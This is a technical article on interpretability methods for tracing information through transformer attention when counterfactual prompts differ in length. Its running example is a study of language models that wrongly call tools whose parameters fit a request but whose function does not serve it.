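# Tracing information pathways through transformer attention with counterfactual inputs that do not align token by token

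## Attention, counterfactual pairs and the alignment problem

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a trained neural network turn its input into its output. In much of the work on language models, researchers run a model on a counterfactual pair, which is two inputs that differ in one chosen factor. They record the internal values in both runs and look for the parts of the model that account for the change in output. The comparison is easy when both inputs have the same length and every word in one has a counterpart at the same place in the other, but realistic prompts usually don't meet this condition.

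*Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies cases such as a user asking an assistant whether "Spider-Man: Miles Morales" is on sale on the Canadian PlayStation Store. The assistant can call only one tool, a piece of outside software that checks for sales on Nintendo Switch games, so it should reply that it has no suitable tool. But the tool takes a game title and a region, the user has mentioned both, and language models often call it anyway. The natural counterfactual keeps the user's question and swaps in a tool that checks the PlayStation store, which makes calling the tool correct. Explaining the model's behaviour would require finding the parts that pick up the difference between the two tools and carry it to the place where the answer begins.

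### How attention moves information

A language model splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on every position separately. Both parts add their outputs to the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

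Information crosses from one position to another only through attention. Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. For a target position $i$, a head multiplies the residual stream vector $x_j$ at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ by a matrix $W_V$, which gives a value vector $v_j$. It then takes a weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplies the sum by a second matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at $i$:

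$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ sets how much the head at target position $i$ takes from source position $j$. The weights also come from a softmax, so for each target they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. In the store example, a head at the last token of the prompt might put a weight of 0.3 on "switch" in the tool's name, which would add 0.3 times the value vector of "switch" to the head's sum. Elhage and colleagues point out that the weights, which determine the source, are separable from the two matrices, which determine what content moves.

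### Why a large attention weight proves little

A token's contribution to a head's output depends on both its attention weight and the length of its value vector. Suppose a head puts 0.7 of its attention on one token whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.3 on another whose value vector has length 2. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.07 to the sum and the second a vector of length 0.6. Attention weights are easy to extract and plot, and many analyses have treated the large ones as the important ones. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) was an early paper to object to this practice.

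Length is only part of it, since two vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore score a token by how far its weighted value vector points along the output $o_i$ of the attention layer. With $\tilde v_j$ for the value vector after multiplication by $W_O$, the score is a product of three terms:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

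The score's three terms are the attention weight, the relative length of the value vector, and the vector's agreement in direction with the output. A token with a negative score pushes against the output. To compare this score with simpler measures, the researchers ranked tokens by each one, set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They repeated the test with the bottom-ranked tokens, whose removal should do little damage if the measure is good. They did not remove sink tokens, because doing so distorts the comparison. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, raw attention weights performed worst of the four measures.

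Sinks are the most visible case of attention weights being misleading. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the input, often a marker with no meaning of its own. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the softmax, which makes the weights add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant, so the surplus goes to the first token. They removed heads one at a time from three models and retested each model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Removing the heads that focused most strongly on the first token changed accuracy little. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue instead that sinks actively dampen the output. On either account, the size of the weight is a poor guide to what the token contributes.

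The opposite error is to assume that a small attention weight means little information is flowing. The blog post *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* describes a toy model that looks up a bit in a memory. With a small memory, the attention weights showed the lookup plainly. With a larger one, flipping the addressed bit changed the output about 99.5% of the time, yet for most addresses the final position put little attention on the addressed cell. This is only a toy model, but it shows that information can travel through small weights spread over several heads and layers.

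Even when a token contributes a lot to a head's output, the contribution may be irrelevant to the decision under study. It might, for example, encode that the text is in English. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) raise a similar doubt about earlier manual analyses, which linked two heads when one attended strongly to the other's position. Testing whether a link matters to the decision requires intervening on it and observing how the output changes.

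### Patching, ablation and the output metric

Activation patching is the standard way to intervene on a model's internal values, or activations. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The first run uses a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. The second uses a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and records the output. The third repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with its stored value from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", the replaced activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

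The method's strength comes from the choice of the second prompt, because whatever the two prompts share drops out of the comparison. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with a prompt about the Louvre locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while pairing it with its Italian translation locates the parts that handle the language.

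The direction of patching also matters. Copying clean values into the corrupted run shows whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted values into the clean run shows whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different questions. If either of two heads can do a job alone, breaking one changes nothing, so a search for necessary parts misses both.

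Zero ablation is a cruder method that sets an internal value to zero and measures the effect, without copying from a second run. Zeroing a single attention weight deletes one term from the head's sum. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching because zero ablation removes everything the value carried, relevant or not, and because zero may be a value that never occurs in the model's ordinary use.

Both methods are slow because every change needs its own run. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, and a prompt of 300 tokens gives each head 45,150 weights, so testing them one by one would take some 46 million runs. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* replaces the separate runs with an estimate. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as a given internal value changes. Multiplying it by the size of the intended change gives an approximate effect, and a single backward pass yields the gradients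 for all values. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly and sometimes misses parts that matter, so Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) propose it as a filter before real patching.

All of these methods need a single number to represent the output. In the store example, the model's first token almost determines whether it calls the tool or refuses. This token is either the special token that opens a tool call or a word such as "I" or "The" that begins a refusal. Liu and colleagues subtract the log-probability of the most likely refusal token from that of the tool-call token. If the tool-call token has probability 0.6 and "I" has 0.3, the difference is $\log 0.6 - \log 0.3 \approx 0.69$. A positive difference means that the tool-call token is more likely. If a change makes the model start to produce malformed text and halves both probabilities, the difference stays at 0.69.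 The plain probability of a tool call would fall to 0.3, which could be mistaken for a shift towards refusal.

A second reason to work with differences of this kind is that parts of the model add to logits, and the same addition can change a probability by a little or a lot depending on where the model started. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. They also warn that a patch that only damages the model pushes all probabilities closer together, which lowers the probability of a confident wrong answer and so is measured as a shift towards the right one.

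### Two ways for positions to mismatch

"The activation of this head" means its activation at a particular position, and copying it into another run assumes that the same position exists there and plays the same role. This condition is called token alignment, which is unrelated to the alignment of AI systems with human aims. The usual examples are designed to satisfy it. When Zhang and Nanda corrupt a prompt by replacing key words, for example, they choose similar words "with equal sequence length".

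Suppose the tool in the store example changes from `check_nintendo_switch_game_on_sale` to `check_playstation_game_on_sale`, while the user's question, which comes later in the prompt, stays the same. If the new name is two tokens shorter and each word of the question is one token, "Canadian" moves from position 40 to position 38, and position 40 now holds "Store". Copying the activation at position 40 from the new run into the old one therefore puts the state of "Store" where the state of "Canadian" should be. The output may well change, but the log-probability difference cannot separate the effect of the better tool from the effect of the misplaced word. Attention weights are worse affected because each has a source position and a target position, and both can be misaligned. The last position of the longer prompt, where the model chooses between calling the tool and refusing, has no counterpart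 in the shorter prompt.

Patching at the tokens before the tool's name changes nothing, even though those tokens line up. Attention in these models runs only backwards, so the state at a position doesn't depend on later tokens, and the two runs are identical up to the first difference. The states worth copying are therefore all in the part where the tokens have shifted.

Equal length does not guarantee alignment either. "On the Canadian PlayStation Store" and "on the PlayStation Store, Canada" might have the same number of tokens in some vocabulary. Patching software would then run without an error but copy activations from the wrong words.

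Researchers often encounter inputs that do not align, and many discard them. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) covers several kinds of damaged input but restricts patching to replaced words and misspellings, and excludes examples of these whose lengths differ. *What's in a Name?* (2026), on how models handle drug names, keeps only the 168 sets of prompts with identical token lengths and a measurable effect. The findings then hold only for the examples that were kept. In the store example, such a filter would keep pairs of shops whose names split into the same number of tokens, which depends on the tokenizer and is unrelated to how models choose tools.

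Other studies force the two prompts to align. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) pads the shorter segments with filler tokens, warns that this may change the model's answer, and drops samples where the logit difference after padding is too large. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) locates section markers in both prompts and maps the positions between them proportionally, which matches the right section but only approximately the right word. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) cuts the longer sequence to the length of the shorter and copies position by position, which on the store prompts would cause the same mix-up of "Store" and "Canadian".

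Another option is to add random noise to the vectors of the key words, which requires no second text and leaves the length unchanged. But adding noise to "switch" does not give it the meaning of "PlayStation", so it cannot stand in for the right tool. Noise also seems to disturb the model in ways that replacing words does not. On a factual recall task in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found peaks two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words, and they suspect that noisy inputs push the model outside the range it was built for.

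Token positions can differ in role across the examples in a dataset, as well as between the two members of a pair. This causes errors when results are averaged, even if nothing is copied from one prompt to another. Researchers average over hundreds of prompts because a finding about one may not hold for others, but an average over "position 40" is meaningful only if position 40 plays the same role in every prompt. Another of Liu and colleagues' queries asks for hiking shoes for men who overpronate, with only a sandals tool available, and its fortieth token has no particular relation to "Canadian".

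Haklay and colleagues describe two older ways to handle inputs that do not align token by token. One is to build the dataset from a single template, such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", so that all examples have the same number of tokens. The other is to use examples that share a few key tokens, which researchers mark by hand. A third way is to ignore position and add up each component's scores over the whole prompt, but then positive scores at one position cancel negative scores at another. Haklay and colleagues measured this effect on a name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Between a ranking of connections with cancellation and one without, 17.1% of the top 1% differed, compared with 3.9% between rankings by the same method on different subsets of the data. Their own method labels spans of text by role and compares spans instead of single positions.

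Solving one of the two alignment problems does not solve the other. The prompts within each pair may match token for token while different pairs vary in length, or all the originals may share a template while every counterfactual lacks a clause. The tool-calling prompts have both problems. Labeling spans of text makes it possible to average across examples, but it does not determine which of eight activations should overwrite which of ten. Zero ablation avoids this matching step because it uses the same value at every position and transfers nothing between runs. However, it gives up the control that made patching attractive. Each score now reflects everything a weight carried, so the contrast between the Switch tool and the PlayStation tool has to be introduced at a later step.

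## Choosing a method when the inputs do not align

Researchers have five options when two prompts don't align token by token: keep only the pairs that do, match a few tokens by role, match whole spans, score each run on its own and compare the scores, or do without a second prompt. These options have different data requirements and answer different questions, so the most convenient one may not explain the decision under study.

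### Keeping only the pairs that align

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a software library for finding circuits, the sets of heads and MLPs responsible for a behaviour. Eleven of its thirteen algorithms need a pair of prompts. Most of these are variants of edge attribution patching, which applies the gradient estimate of attribution patching to the connections between components. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the basic score is

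$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_v}$$

where $x_u$ and $x'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ in the original and the counterfactual run, and the gradient measures how fast the output metric $\mathcal{L}$ changes with the input to $v$. Each output contains one vector per token, and the subtraction pairs these vectors by position, so both prompts need the same number of tokens.

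By default, CircuitKIT drops every pair whose token counts differ. Users can instead pad the counterfactual question with neutral tokens or turn the check off. In a refusal test that paired harmful requests with benign ones, the filter kept 265 of 334 pairs. Losing a fifth of the data may be acceptable, but a tool-calling dataset would probably lose far more, because its counterfactuals replace a whole tool definition and two definitions rarely have the same length.

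The length requirement also limits the checks researchers can run afterwards. Seth and colleagues wanted to know whether their refusal circuit would still work after harmless changes to the prompt. They could test paraphrases of equal length, but the library rejected variants that changed the length, such as those with an added irrelevant sentence. This is a serious gap for a circuit meant to explain behaviour on realistic prompts.

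Aligned pairs are still worth using when the question allows them, because they let researchers copy activations and observe the effect directly. Some questions about tool calling allow them, for instance when changing a single verb changes whether a call is appropriate.

### Matching roles or spans

When only a few tokens matter, the others don't need counterparts. The best-known example is indirect object identification, a task from a 2022 study of GPT-2 small. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" and should continue with "Mary". *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) reports that the study found a circuit of 26 heads and described what they do at a few tokens identified by role: the indirect object ("Mary"), the two mentions of the subject ("John"), and the last token. Some heads detect the repeated name at the second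 "John", others use this information at the last token to suppress "John", and a third group copies "Mary" to the output. Every sentence in the task has tokens in these roles, wherever the names appear.

Matching by role requires each role to sit on one identifiable token. It also assumes that the model handles a role the same way in every sentence, and there is evidence against this. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence and grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clean groups, depending on whether the indirect object came before or after the subject. The same head copied the name in both groups, but very different signals determined where it attended. Averaging over all sentences would correctly identify the copying head but hide that the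 model finds the name in at least two ways. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by surface wording instead.

The tool-calling prompts already fail the one-token condition. The last token has the same role in every prompt, and one could also mark the last token of the tool's name. But the user's need in the store example depends on "Canadian", "PlayStation" and "Store" together, and the request for hiking shoes has no three words that correspond to them.

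Grouping tokens into spans removes the one-token condition. Researchers label the tool definition, the user query and so on in every prompt, whatever their length, and add up the scores within each label. The prompts must have the same sections, and a person or program must mark where each section begins and ends. This method also loses detail, because researchers can't tell from a score for the whole tool definition whether the model read the tool's name or its list of parameters, unless the two have separate labels.

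### Comparing scores instead of copying activations

Researchers can avoid matching activations by ablating parts of the model within each run. They might delete an attention weight in the run with the Nintendo tool and record the change in output, do the same for the weights in the run with the PlayStation tool, and then compare only the resulting scores. They still have to give the scores a common label, such as "this head, reading the tool definition from the last token", so they usually combine this approach with spans, as Liu and colleagues do in Contrastive Attention Attribution (CAA).

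Heimersheim and Nanda warned that setting a value to zero can put the model in a state it never otherwise reaches. In CircuitKIT, Seth and colleagues found circuits for indirect object identification in six models and tested each circuit twice. The circuits recovered between 91% and 100% of the behaviour when everything outside them was replaced with values from the counterfactual run, but between 24% and 100% when everything outside was set to zero. The refusal circuit recovered 85% of the gap between harmful and benign requests with copied values, but with zeros the model leaned further towards complying with harmful requests than the intact model did with benign ones.

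These tests disrupt the model much more than deleting one attention weight does. For the refusal circuit, the researchers zeroed 108 of 364 heads and MLPs at once. The tests are therefore better evidence about how to test a finished pathway than about how to score a single weight. Subtraction should also help, because it cancels damage that zeroing causes equally in both runs. But the damage may not be equal. If one tool definition is much longer than the other, for example, deleting a weight may disturb one run more than the other, and the difference would look like an effect of the tool.

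### Tracing an output back through a single run

Several methods use only one prompt, so they need no counterfactual and no token alignment. They work backward from the model's output, dividing the credit for it among the parts that produced it.

Information flow routes, which Ferrando and Voita introduced in 2024, is an early method of this kind. It follows the residual stream backward from the output and assigns credit to each contribution by its size. Chen and colleagues point out two weaknesses. The scores have no sign, so they don't distinguish a head that suppresses the answer from one that promotes it. The method also traces only the value vectors, meaning the content that heads move, and not how the attention weights were computed.

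Dual Path Attribution follows both. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, describe it under its newer name; the programme of the ICML conference lists it as *Dual Path Attribution*. The method relies on the fact that, leaving normalisation aside, a token's logit is the dot product of the final residual stream with a fixed vector for that token. It carries this fixed vector backward through the layers. At each position $i$ and layer $l$ it arrives at an effective target $t_i^{(l)}$, the direction in which a vector at that place would push the logit up. The score of the vector $x_i^{(l)}$ found there is then

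$$S = x_i^{(l)\top}\, t_i^{(l)}$$

The method moves the target back through an attention layer by approximating the layer as linear and splitting it into a content pathway and a control pathway. The content pathway runs through the value vectors, with the attention weights fixed. The control pathway runs through the queries and keys, which a head compares to set those weights. By default, the method gives each pathway half the weight, and it treats the MLPs similarly. If a head at the last token of the store prompt attends to "switch", the method uses the content pathway to credit "switch" with what the head copied, and the control pathway to credit whatever made the head attend to "switch".

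Scoring everything takes one forward and one backward pass. On a set of reading comprehension questions, Jantsch and colleagues needed about 2 minutes, compared with 90 minutes for activation patching. They also compared the scores of all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with exact activation patching on indirect object identification. The correlation was 0.80, and 70% of the top 20 heads were the same. Among the heads with a real effect, the two methods always gave the same sign. This is good agreement for a method that doesn't use the second prompt, though it comes from one task with a short, regular prompt.

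The same researchers also tested information flow routes. They blanked out tokens in a set of factual sentences, following the method's ranking of their importance, and this ranking did worse than a random one. They were comparing the method with their own, so this result needs independent confirmation.

Dual Path Attribution explains the logit of one token, so it misses heads that work by lowering the logits of competing tokens. For example, if the target were the tool-call token alone, it would miss a head that makes the model call the tool by suppressing "I" and "The". Starting from a difference between two logits, as Chen and colleagues do in part of their work, should reduce the problem.

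Their method, Unpack, uses a similar backward recursion but treats both attention and MLPs as lookups, in which the input selects among stored or computed values and the output is their weighted sum. Unpack first measures how far each component's output points towards the target token. For a head, it divides that credit among the source tokens according to what each contributed, and then among the earlier components that shaped the head's queries, keys and values. It repeats this until all the credit has reached the input tokens. The result includes whole routes with their signs. For instance, one route in GPT-2 small starts at the second mention of the subject, passes through the first MLP, and enters a suppressing head at the last token through its values.

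Details of the recursion make a large difference. Chen and colleagues tested several versions on 100 sentences. The correct name, such as "Mary", received the most credit in between 1% and 21% of the sentences with the three versions that traced only the keys, and in 97% with the best version that traced queries, keys and values. Part of the gap comes from credit that collects on the first token, the attention sink. When that token is excluded, the key-only versions reach between 38% and 58%, and the best version 98%. Chen and colleagues have tested Unpack only on this task, where they could tell which version was right because they already knew the correct answer. Nobody knows the correct answer for the tool-calling prompts.

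### Explaining why a head attends where it does

Tracing a route through a head does not explain why the head attended to the token the information came from. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) address this question in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, after finding that their earlier work at Anthropic often missed the crucial step. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Their earlier graphs showed that the answer came from the first "Sally", but not why the model attended to that token.

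Before the softmax, the score that a head gives to a source token depends on just two vectors, the residual stream $x_q$ at the target (the query side) and $x_k$ at the source (the key side). Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. If $x_q$ is a sum of features $f_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and $x_k$ a sum of features $g_j$ with strengths $b_j$, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

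$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, f_i^\top W_{QK}\, g_j$$

The full version also has terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoders fail to reproduce. In the "Aunt Sally" example, features at the first "Sally" that represent the name of an aunt or uncle made a large contribution. When the researchers removed these features from the keys of the relevant heads, the model began to predict generic aunt names. They had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the others, apparently because other heads compensate when some stop attending.

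This method requires a trained autoencoder for every layer, which few models have. It also explains each attention score in isolation, although the softmax makes the attention a token receives depend on the other tokens' scores too. A head may attend to "switch" because "switch" scores high or because everything else scores low, and finding out which still takes manual inspection.

ACC++, the tracing method of Franco and colleagues, takes the competition into account and needs no autoencoders. It builds on *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025). For a head that attends from one token to another, it first splits the residual stream at both tokens into the outputs of earlier components. It then splits each output along the directions that the head's $W_{QK}$ matrix responds to, which gives a long list of candidate signals. It ranks these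 by their effect on the attention weight and removes them one at a time, recomputing the softmax, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are taken as the explanation for the head's attention. Repeating the procedure on the heads that sent those signals produces a circuit for that one prompt.

Including the softmax makes the circuits much smaller. For indirect object identification in Gemma-2 2B, the average fell from 688 components under the older method to 87. The circuits still depend on the chosen threshold, and ACC++ does not trace signals back through MLPs. If an MLP in the store example combined "PlayStation" from the query with "Switch" from the tool and wrote a signal for the mismatch, ACC++ could find the signal but could not trace it to those two words.

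### What contributed and what changes

Single-run methods show what contributed to an output, while a contrast shows what changes when one factor changes, so the two can rank the same parts in opposite orders. Suppose that with the Nintendo tool, one head attends to the instruction that introduces the tools and adds 2.0 to the log-probability difference in favour of a call, while a second head attends to the tool's name and subtracts 0.3. With the PlayStation tool, the first head again adds 2.0, but the second now adds 0.4. Tracing either run alone ranks the first head far above the second. Subtracting the Nintendo run from the PlayStation run gives the first head 0 and the second 0.7, because only the second head's contribution depends on whether the tool fits.

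Neither ranking is wrong. The head that reads the instruction may be necessary for calling any tool, and contrasting these two tools would never reveal that. But in the store example, we want to know why the model treats an unsuitable tool like a suitable one, and a list of everything that favours a call doesn't explain that.

In their work on Unpack, Chen and colleagues in effect scored two sets of runs separately and compared them by role. They realised that a high score for "Mary" proves little, because whenever a model copies a name, the place it copied from receives credit. To isolate the detection of the repeated name, they added control sentences with three different names. In these, the last name mentioned received a credit of 23.9 for predicting itself. In the original sentences, where the name in that place is a repeat, the figure was 7.3, close to the 8.7 for an unrelated name.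 This drop, which no single run could have shown, is the evidence for suppression.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object to contrasts in *Beyond Patching* because different counterfactuals for the same task can lead to different circuits, so a result may reflect the design of the prompts more than the model. They replace counterfactuals with paraphrases, compute how the loss on each would change with the model's weights, and keep the directions that the paraphrases share. This ranks heads and MLP matrices for the task as a whole, without token positions, so it can't identify an attention link. Their objection is strong when researchers claim to have found *the* circuit for a task, but weaker when researchers ask about a particular factor, because the result should then depend on which factor was changed. Researchers who ask about one factor do have to make sure that the two inputs differ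 only in that factor.

The tool-calling prompts need a method that scores each run separately and compares the scores by span. This is because the question is about a contrast, the prompts differ in length and so can't be copied between by position, and the relevant details aren't confined to single tokens. The table shows when the other methods are better.

| Question | Data available | Suitable method | Main risk |
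|---|---|---|---|
| Which activations carry the difference between two inputs? | Pairs with equal length and the same role at each position | Activation patching, or edge attribution patching for speed | The result may hold only for the pairs that survive the filter |
| What happens at a few key tokens? | Varied sentences that share a few one-token roles | Comparison by role | Sentences with the same roles may use different mechanisms |
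| Which sections of the prompt does the model draw on? | Prompts of any length with the same sections | Scores added up by span | Badly drawn boundaries mix different kinds of information |
| Which attention links matter more under one condition than another? | Pairs or groups of any length that differ in one factor | Ablation within each run, then subtraction by span | Zeroing may disturb the two runs unequally |
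| Which tokens and components produced this output? | A single prompt | Dual Path Attribution or Unpack | Most of the credit may go to parts unrelated to the factor of interest |
| Why did a head attend to this token? | A single prompt, plus trained autoencoders for feature pairs | ACC++ or attribution of attention scores | Explaining the attention does not show that the decision depends on it |
| Which heads serve a task however it is worded? | Paraphrases of each prompt | The paraphrase method of Zhang and colleagues | The ranking contains no source or target tokens |

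## Building pairs that change one factor

In tool calling, it is hard to build two groups of prompts that differ in only one factor, because a tool that serves the user's goal usually also has parameters that fit the details of the request. Liu and colleagues built a dataset, SABEval, in which these two properties do not always occur together, and then changed each separately.

### Relevance and fit

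A tool $t$ has a function $f_t$, and a user writes a query $q$ with a goal $g_q$. The tool is semantically relevant when its function serves that goal. Liu and colleagues write $f_t \not\equiv g_q$ when the tool is irrelevant, as with the Nintendo tool in the store example.

Structural alignment concerns the tool's parameters, the slots that the model fills in when it makes a call. Let $\mathcal{P}_t$ be the set of parameters and $\mathcal{A}_q$ the set of attributes, meaning the details in the query that could fill a slot. The indicator

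$$b_{t,q} = \mathbb{I}(\mathcal{A}_q \cong \mathcal{P}_t)$$

equals 1 if the two sets match one to one, with every attribute a valid value for its parameter and nothing left over on either side. "Spider-Man: Miles Morales" fits `game_title` and "Canadian" fits `region`, so $b_{t,q} = 1$. "PlayStation" doesn't count as an attribute here because it belongs to the goal. The line between the two depends on how someone designed the tool, since a more general one could have had a `platform` parameter.

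According to Liu and colleagues, earlier tests of whether models refuse irrelevant tools mostly paired each query with a tool drawn at random. The question about the PlayStation sale might come with a tool that recommends sandals and takes a foot condition and a gender as parameters. The tool is irrelevant and its parameters don't fit the question, so a refusal doesn't show which problem the model detected.

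### Sibling tools

SABEval borrows an idea from object-oriented programming, where different classes of object can share one interface. The researchers started with tools from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and ACEBench. They dropped tools whose parameters contained further parameters, and made all remaining parameters required. In each tool, they replaced the specific item it dealt with with a placeholder, so the Nintendo tool became the template `check_<game_platform>_game_on_sale`. They listed values for each placeholder, such as Nintendo Switch, PlayStation and Xbox for this one.

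Every value had to make sense with the same parameters, and a tool made for one value had to be useless for queries about another. Filling in the placeholder with different values therefore yields sibling tools, which have the same parameters but mutually exclusive functions.

GPT-4o wrote at least five queries for each tool. Every query had to give a specific value for each parameter, mention the tool's class by its exact name, and need no clarification. The researchers then paired each query with a sibling of the tool it was written for. For example, they paired the PlayStation question with the Nintendo tool. These prompts never include the right tool, so any call is an error.

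The 101 templates have nine sibling tools each on average. Each template has ten pairings, and each pairing has five queries, which gives 5,050 instances in the base dataset, $D_0$. Many of the tools are simple. 46 templates have one parameter, 41 have two, and 14 have three or four.

Annotators judge which tools are "mutually exclusive", and some cases are less clear-cut than others. The published example, a tool that looks up an athlete's profile, has siblings for both soccer and futsal. Trying the soccer tool for a futsal player counts as much as an error as checking the Nintendo store for a PlayStation sale, although some users might think the soccer tool is worth trying.

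Four extensions, $D_1$ to $D_4$, add one to four parameters, respectively, to every template. GPT-4o proposed the parameters, and the researchers checked them by hand. The researchers then generated new queries that supply the extra values, but kept the sibling pairings from $D_0$. Each extension adds one more detail that fits a parameter without making the tool any more useful.

### How often models call the wrong tool

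Liu and colleagues measure behaviour by the tool invocation rate, the share of inputs on which the tool-call token $w_{\text{tool}}$ is the most likely next token in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$:

$$\text{TIR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\Big(\arg\max_{w \in \mathcal{V}} P(w \mid q_i, t_i) = w_{\text{tool}}\Big)$$

This takes a single forward pass per prompt. The measure would also count a response in which the model opens a call and then invents a tool, but the researchers read the full responses on $D_0$ and found none.

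The experiments covered three sizes of Qwen3, with its reasoning mode off, and two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that other developers had fine-tuned for tool use. The table gives tool invocation rates in percent. In the first column, each query came with a random tool.

| Model | Random tool | $D_0$ | $D_1$ | $D_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16 | 40.0 | 60.4 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04 | 34.3 | 53.4 | 83.1 |
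| Qwen3-14B | 0.04 | 41.9 | 60.4 | 90.4 |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 0.12 | 40.7 | 54.7 | 71.5 |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 0.00 | 10.5 | 18.5 | 40.0 |

The models almost never call a random tool, but four of the five call a sibling tool on more than a third of the prompts. The rate rises with every added parameter, and Qwen3-14B reaches 90.4% on $D_4$. Liu and colleagues name this structural alignment bias, meaning that the models call a tool because the details fit its parameters, even though it doesn't serve the goal.

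The gap between the first two columns overstates the effect of fit, because a random tool also differs from a sibling in topic. The Nintendo tool is at least about video game sales, while the sandals tool is unrelated to the question. A model that ignored parameters and refused every tool on a distant topic would also show a large gap. The counterfactuals below are better evidence because they keep the topic fixed.

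The near-zero rates also don't hold on every earlier test. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) ran the BFCL test in which all available tools are irrelevant. A group of leading models that included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro made wrong calls in 19.8% of cases on average, and a group of open models did so in 37.5%. BFCL had therefore already exposed a serious problem, although its results don't show how much of the problem comes from parameters that fit. The results also make it less likely that only small open models, like those Liu and colleagues tested, make wrong calls.

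### Four counterfactuals

A counterfactual in SABEval keeps the user's query and changes the tool. Three of the four types break structural alignment and leave the tool irrelevant. On the store example, they work as follows:

- Substitution replaces `region` with `include_dlc`, which asks whether to include downloadable extras. "Canadian" now has no slot, and the new slot has no value.
- Removal deletes `region`. "Canadian" has no slot, but the remaining parameter has its value.
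- Addition keeps both parameters and adds `include_dlc`. Every detail has a slot, but one slot is empty.

The fourth type supplies the right tool, `check_playstation_game_on_sale`, with the original two parameters, which makes the tool relevant without changing the structural alignment. Liu and colleagues call this type the semantic counterfactual and refer to the other three types as structural counterfactuals.

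They applied the structural changes to $D_1$ one parameter at a time. To keep the altered tools plausible, they took the new parameters from those GPT-4o had already proposed for the same template. The table shows the tool invocation rates in percent, including those for a larger Qwen3 model that they tested separately.

| Model | Original | Addition | Removal | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
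| Qwen3-4B | 60.4 | 52.9 | 33.8 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.4 | 46.2 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.4 | 50.2 | 35.3 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.2 | 55.4 | 41.5 | 34.5 |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 54.7 | 30.1 | 35.5 | 28.4 |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 18.5 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 3.2 |

Each change lowers the rate in every model. Substitution cuts it by 45% to 57% in the Qwen3 models and by 83% in Watt-Tool. This is good evidence that the fit between details and parameters influences the decision, because the user's words, the topic and the tool's stated function stay the same.

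For the Qwen3 models, a detail without a slot matters much more than a slot without a value. Removal alone accounts for most of the effect of substitution, while addition lowers the rate by only 7 to 10 points. The other two models respond strongly to an empty slot, and in Watt-Tool addition lowers the rate slightly more than substitution does. This is probably partly because the default system prompts for ToolACE and Watt-Tool include instructions to point out when no function is suitable and when the question lacks a required parameter. The default Qwen3 prompt contains neither instruction, so differences between these models partly reflect their prompts. However, the instruction to point out unsuitable functions doesn't prevent wrong calls by itself, since ToolACE still makes the wrong call on 40.7% of $D_0$.

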